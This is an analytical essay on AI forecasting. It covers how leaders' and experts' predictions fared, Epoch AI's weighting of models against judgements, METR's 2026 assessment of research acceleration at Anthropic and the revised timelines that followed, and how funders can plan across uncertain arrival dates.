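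### Scoring the company leaders

Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18. The upper end of that range is three times the leaders' forecast, though he concludes that they were only a little too optimistic. If their longer forecasts are off by the same factor, something they expect in three years could take nine.

Some of the AI company leaders' best-known predictions missed their deadlines. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought that he was probably wrong but that the true figure might still be high. The AI Forecast Ledger counts Amodei's prediction as a miss, along with one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This tally doesn't contradict Todd,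 who was asking how far off the leaders' forecasts were. The site selects the most prominent predictions and checks whether they came true on time, so a prediction that came true six months late would count as a miss even though it was close.

The best case for listening to optimists comes from mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd himself gave it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the prize problems, though mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

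But according to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* also includes a prediction that gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's "o-series" models solving a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025, which did not happen. Someone who chose between optimists and sceptics based on one question could easily have chosen differently based on another.

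### How many separate mistakes?

The long list of AI forecasts that were too low makes the case against superforecasters look stronger than it is. If each group is treated as a single forecaster, the experts gave the tournament's four AI outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by the product of these ratios, about 65 to 1. If a single cause lay behind all four, the evidence would be about as strong as that from one typical outcome, or roughly 3 to 1.

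The true figure is probably much closer to 3 to 1, because all four tests measure similar language models, and anyone who underestimated how fast those models would improve was likely to be wrong on every test. Mathematics also comes up repeatedly, in MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH between 2021 and 2023. His finding confirms the mistake but adds little independent evidence, because it concerns much the same models and one of the same tests.

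Todd attributes some of his forecasting errors to not fully appreciating that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same number of percentage points each time will forecast too low on every benchmark that starts near zero. The mistake is easy to correct, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he did.

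It would be risky to raise every new AI forecast by the size of past errors, because forecasters may already have adjusted. The people who answered after o3 did, and their forecasts for FrontierMath were too high. The survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was also seven points too high.

### Benchmarks and effects on society

Forecasters who accurately predict AI's benchmark scores don't necessarily predict its wider effects well. Todd and most of the forecasters he discusses expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and they were right, even though many of them had underestimated AI's abilities. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right so far, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Someone who had known the benchmark scores in advance might well have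 overestimated the effect on jobs.

The errors about effects also went in different directions. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster expected more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology, but only about half the actual revenue. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates the real lead at zero to two months.

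Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Poor data can't fully explain why they underestimated revenue. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, and many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given a forecast of only $19 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

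## Using the three methods together

No method did best in every comparison, so there is a case for using all of them. In 2023 Epoch AI tried this to forecast the arrival of transformative AI. It collected five models and five forecasts based on judgement, and eight of its staff weighted each one by how much they trusted it. The table shows the average weights, which add up to 1 within each group.

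| Source | Kind | Chance by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Model | 47% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Model | 11% | 0.28 |
| Past jumps in the economy's growth rate | Model | 8% | 0.16 |
| Progress towards copying a brain in software | Model | 25% | 0.03 |
| A count of major AI discoveries | Model | 8% | 0.03 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | Judgement | 60% | 0.40 |
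| Metaculus | Judgement | 63% | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra's own forecast | Judgement | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky's forecast | Judgement | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | Judgement | 40% | 0.08 |

Epoch AI combined the models' forecasts into a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the judgement-based forecasts into a 57% chance. For the models, it took a weighted arithmetic mean, treating each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. For the judgements, it used the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already considered everything they knew.

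The arithmetic mean of the models in the table is actually 29%. Epoch AI averaged curves it had fitted to each forecast, which probably explains the difference. The geometric mean of the models' odds is 24%. The judgements average 57% by either rule because they are close together.

Epoch AI warned that its results depended on the weights and even more on the rule for combining them. But for the 2050 figure, the weights matter more than the rule. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. When each person's weights are used alone, the combined 2050 figure ranges from 16% to 41% for the models, but only from 54% to 59% for the judgements.

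Some of the inputs are also Epoch AI's own guesses. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the 2060 and 2100 estimates. The curve gave a 24% chance by 2030, a figure Karnofsky never stated, and Epoch AI warned that it might misrepresent him.

Nobody can score either total yet. Forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, which favours the judgements, but those new dates are judgements too. Cotra's model, which had half the weight, used a growth rate that turned out to be badly wrong.

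### Counting the same evidence twice

Epoch AI kept the two groups apart because it saw models as roughly supplying a prior and judgements as supplying a *posterior*, the probability after considering the remaining evidence. Moving from 27% to 57% multiplies the odds by 3.6, so forecasters who started from the models would have needed other evidence that was 3.6 times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2050 as if it wasn't.

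On this reading, someone who trusts the forecasters should use 57%. Averaging the two totals to get 42% would count the models twice, because the forecasters had already taken them into account. Averaging would be reasonable if the forecasters had never looked at the models. Nobody recorded how much each forecaster relied on each model, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters had rejected the models' methods or had accepted the methods and changed the inputs.

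At least some of the judgements drew on the models. Cotra's own forecast came from her biological anchors model with revised inputs, and Karnofsky had used several of the models in the table. Together, these two received 29% of the weight given to judgements. Staff who trusted Cotra's model also tended to give more weight to her forecast.

Suppose a model gives 40% and a forecaster's independent impression is 70%. The forecaster averages the two and reports 55%. A reader who then averages the 55% with the model's 40% gets 47.5%. The reader believes they gave the model half the weight, but they gave it three quarters.

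Expert opinion can also influence models. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a slower doubling time for his model partly because two people he respects believed in one. If an earlier model had helped form their belief, some of that model's output would have become an input to his. Modellers can best guard against such double counting by publishing the model's raw result, their own adjustments and the origin of each input separately, so that readers can see which parts they have already counted.

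### METR at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many forecasters to change their minds within days, and all three methods played a part. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

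METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval assumes one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested, as explanations for the 1.4, that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

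Readers can't check most of the rest. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove anything not already public. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

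Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff did not fully agree with one another either.

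### The forecasts that followed

Five days later the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

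They then changed their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose AIs alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now expected this AI in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They said METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

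The report contained less new public evidence than the size of this change suggests. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and at 1.7 in a later document about its Haiku 5.5 model. Adding newer, unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9. thezvi argued that anyone who made a major revision because of the report had probably revised too slowly before it.

The report was more useful for ruling out an explanation. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was speeding up, partly because one impressive model might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

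People who accept that conclusion, or the 80% figure, are deferring to METR. That is reasonable, because METR's staff had seen data that outsiders had not. But they should adopt METR's doubts as well as its central estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so there would have been little to revise. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

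According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had rejected a similar staff survey as evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

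Insiders' public statements can also be true without being very informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. That estimate was described as more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up above two was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

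The rest of the change came from refitting models to the new figures. The table shows when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive according to Lifland and colleagues' methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 |
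| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

These dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company, and the last method relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. To get the earliest date, the group also discarded more than 96% of the model's simulated histories because AI sped up research too slowly in them. The remaining histories match the measurement, but they keep the model's structure, and a result this surprising is a reason to doubt that structure. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

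A surprising measurement can also be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully believed the model's 4% should put the chance that the speed-up is real at only 25%. Someone who doubted the model and started at 20% should end up at 67%. The AI Futures forecasters accepted METR's estimate readily, which showed that they hadn't fully believed the 4%. Their doubt was sensible, given how often they had found mistakes in their models.

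Several other people revised their forecasts too, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. These revisions should mostly count as one piece of evidence, since they followed from the same report. thezvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

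### Which method for which question

An explicit model deserves more weight than expert opinion when a well-tested theory covers the technology and the model's conclusion would hold even with large errors in the inputs. Frisch and Peierls's conclusion held despite a 77-fold error. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so a model of AI progress doesn't deserve the same weight just because it contains equations.

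The trend is the best starting point for forecasting a quantity that people have measured consistently for years. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, when a forecast covers a longer period than the data, more of the expected error comes from having the wrong trend than from random shocks. A growth rate measured since 2024 is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting 2027 but a poor one for 2035.

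Insiders' private information matters most for questions about the near future of their own organization. An employee who has used an unreleased model knows more than any outsider about what the company will release next, but may know no more than outsiders about how quickly hospitals will use it. For questions that will resolve soon and have no clear trend, such as whether a law will pass, a combined forecast from people with good forecasting records is hard to beat.

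Most important questions are mixtures of these, so it helps to split them up. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that AI will do most paid work by 2035. They give a 30% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. If that happens, they give a 60% chance to AI doing most paid work by 2035, and if it doesn't, 20%. The total is 32%. After reading a report from inside a laboratory, they raise the 30% to 50%, which raises the total to only 40%. The total also depends on how fast firms adopt AI and what governments allow, and METR's report contains little about either.

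### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they considered basing such estimates on past frequencies, a theory, or someone's judgement. They argued that there is no suitable reference class, that no theory yields a number, and that nobody can measure how good anyone's judgement is about such rare events. They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

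Outcomes provide little evidence about which of two forecasts of rare events is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, that favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. The experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed by a factor of about eight, 3% against 0.38%, on a single event that can't be repeated.

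The argument is weaker against timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves considered forecasts of AI milestones more useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But that record mostly covers the next few years, and the disputed dates are often further away.

Another reply is that officials can't avoid the question, because a government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were small, whether or not it wrote down a number. The same is true of charities, as in Rohin Shah's example of a funder choosing between AI and pandemics. Officials do need some estimate, but that doesn't make the available estimates any better, or justify a policy that is sensible if the risk is 3% and foolish if it is 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

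### Planning for a range of dates

The same approach works for timelines. After METR's report, thezvi argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

A funder might have to split a budget between two projects, each of which helps only if it is finished before a transformative technology arrives. The quick project takes two years. The slow one takes ten, but does three times as much good for the same money if it is finished in time. The benefit of each grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so the first million does more good than the second. The table shows the best way to split the budget under a short timeline, a long one, and an equal mixture of the two.

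| Timeline | Chance of more than 2 years | Chance of more than 10 years | Best share for the quick project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 65% | 15% | 68% |
| Long | 95% | 60% | 22% |
| Equal mixture | 80% | 37.5% | 34% |

Both projects get a substantial share in every row. If the mixture is right, a funder who believed only in the short timeline and spent 68% on the quick project would lose about 6% of the achievable benefit. A funder who put everything into the quick project would lose 42%. So a funder who splits money between the two projects doesn't need a very accurate timeline, which partly answers the worry that the probabilities are unreliable.

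Some decisions can't be split between possible arrival dates. A student considering a five-year doctorate may think there is a 40% chance that the technology will arrive before they finish and make the degree useless. The doctorate is then worth taking only if, in the remaining 60% of cases, it would make them at least 1.7 times as useful as they would be without it. A field can still prepare for several dates if its students make different choices.

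Governments and companies can also commit in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level, so they don't have to forecast the date. But someone has to take the measurement and publish it in time. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the automation of its research. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
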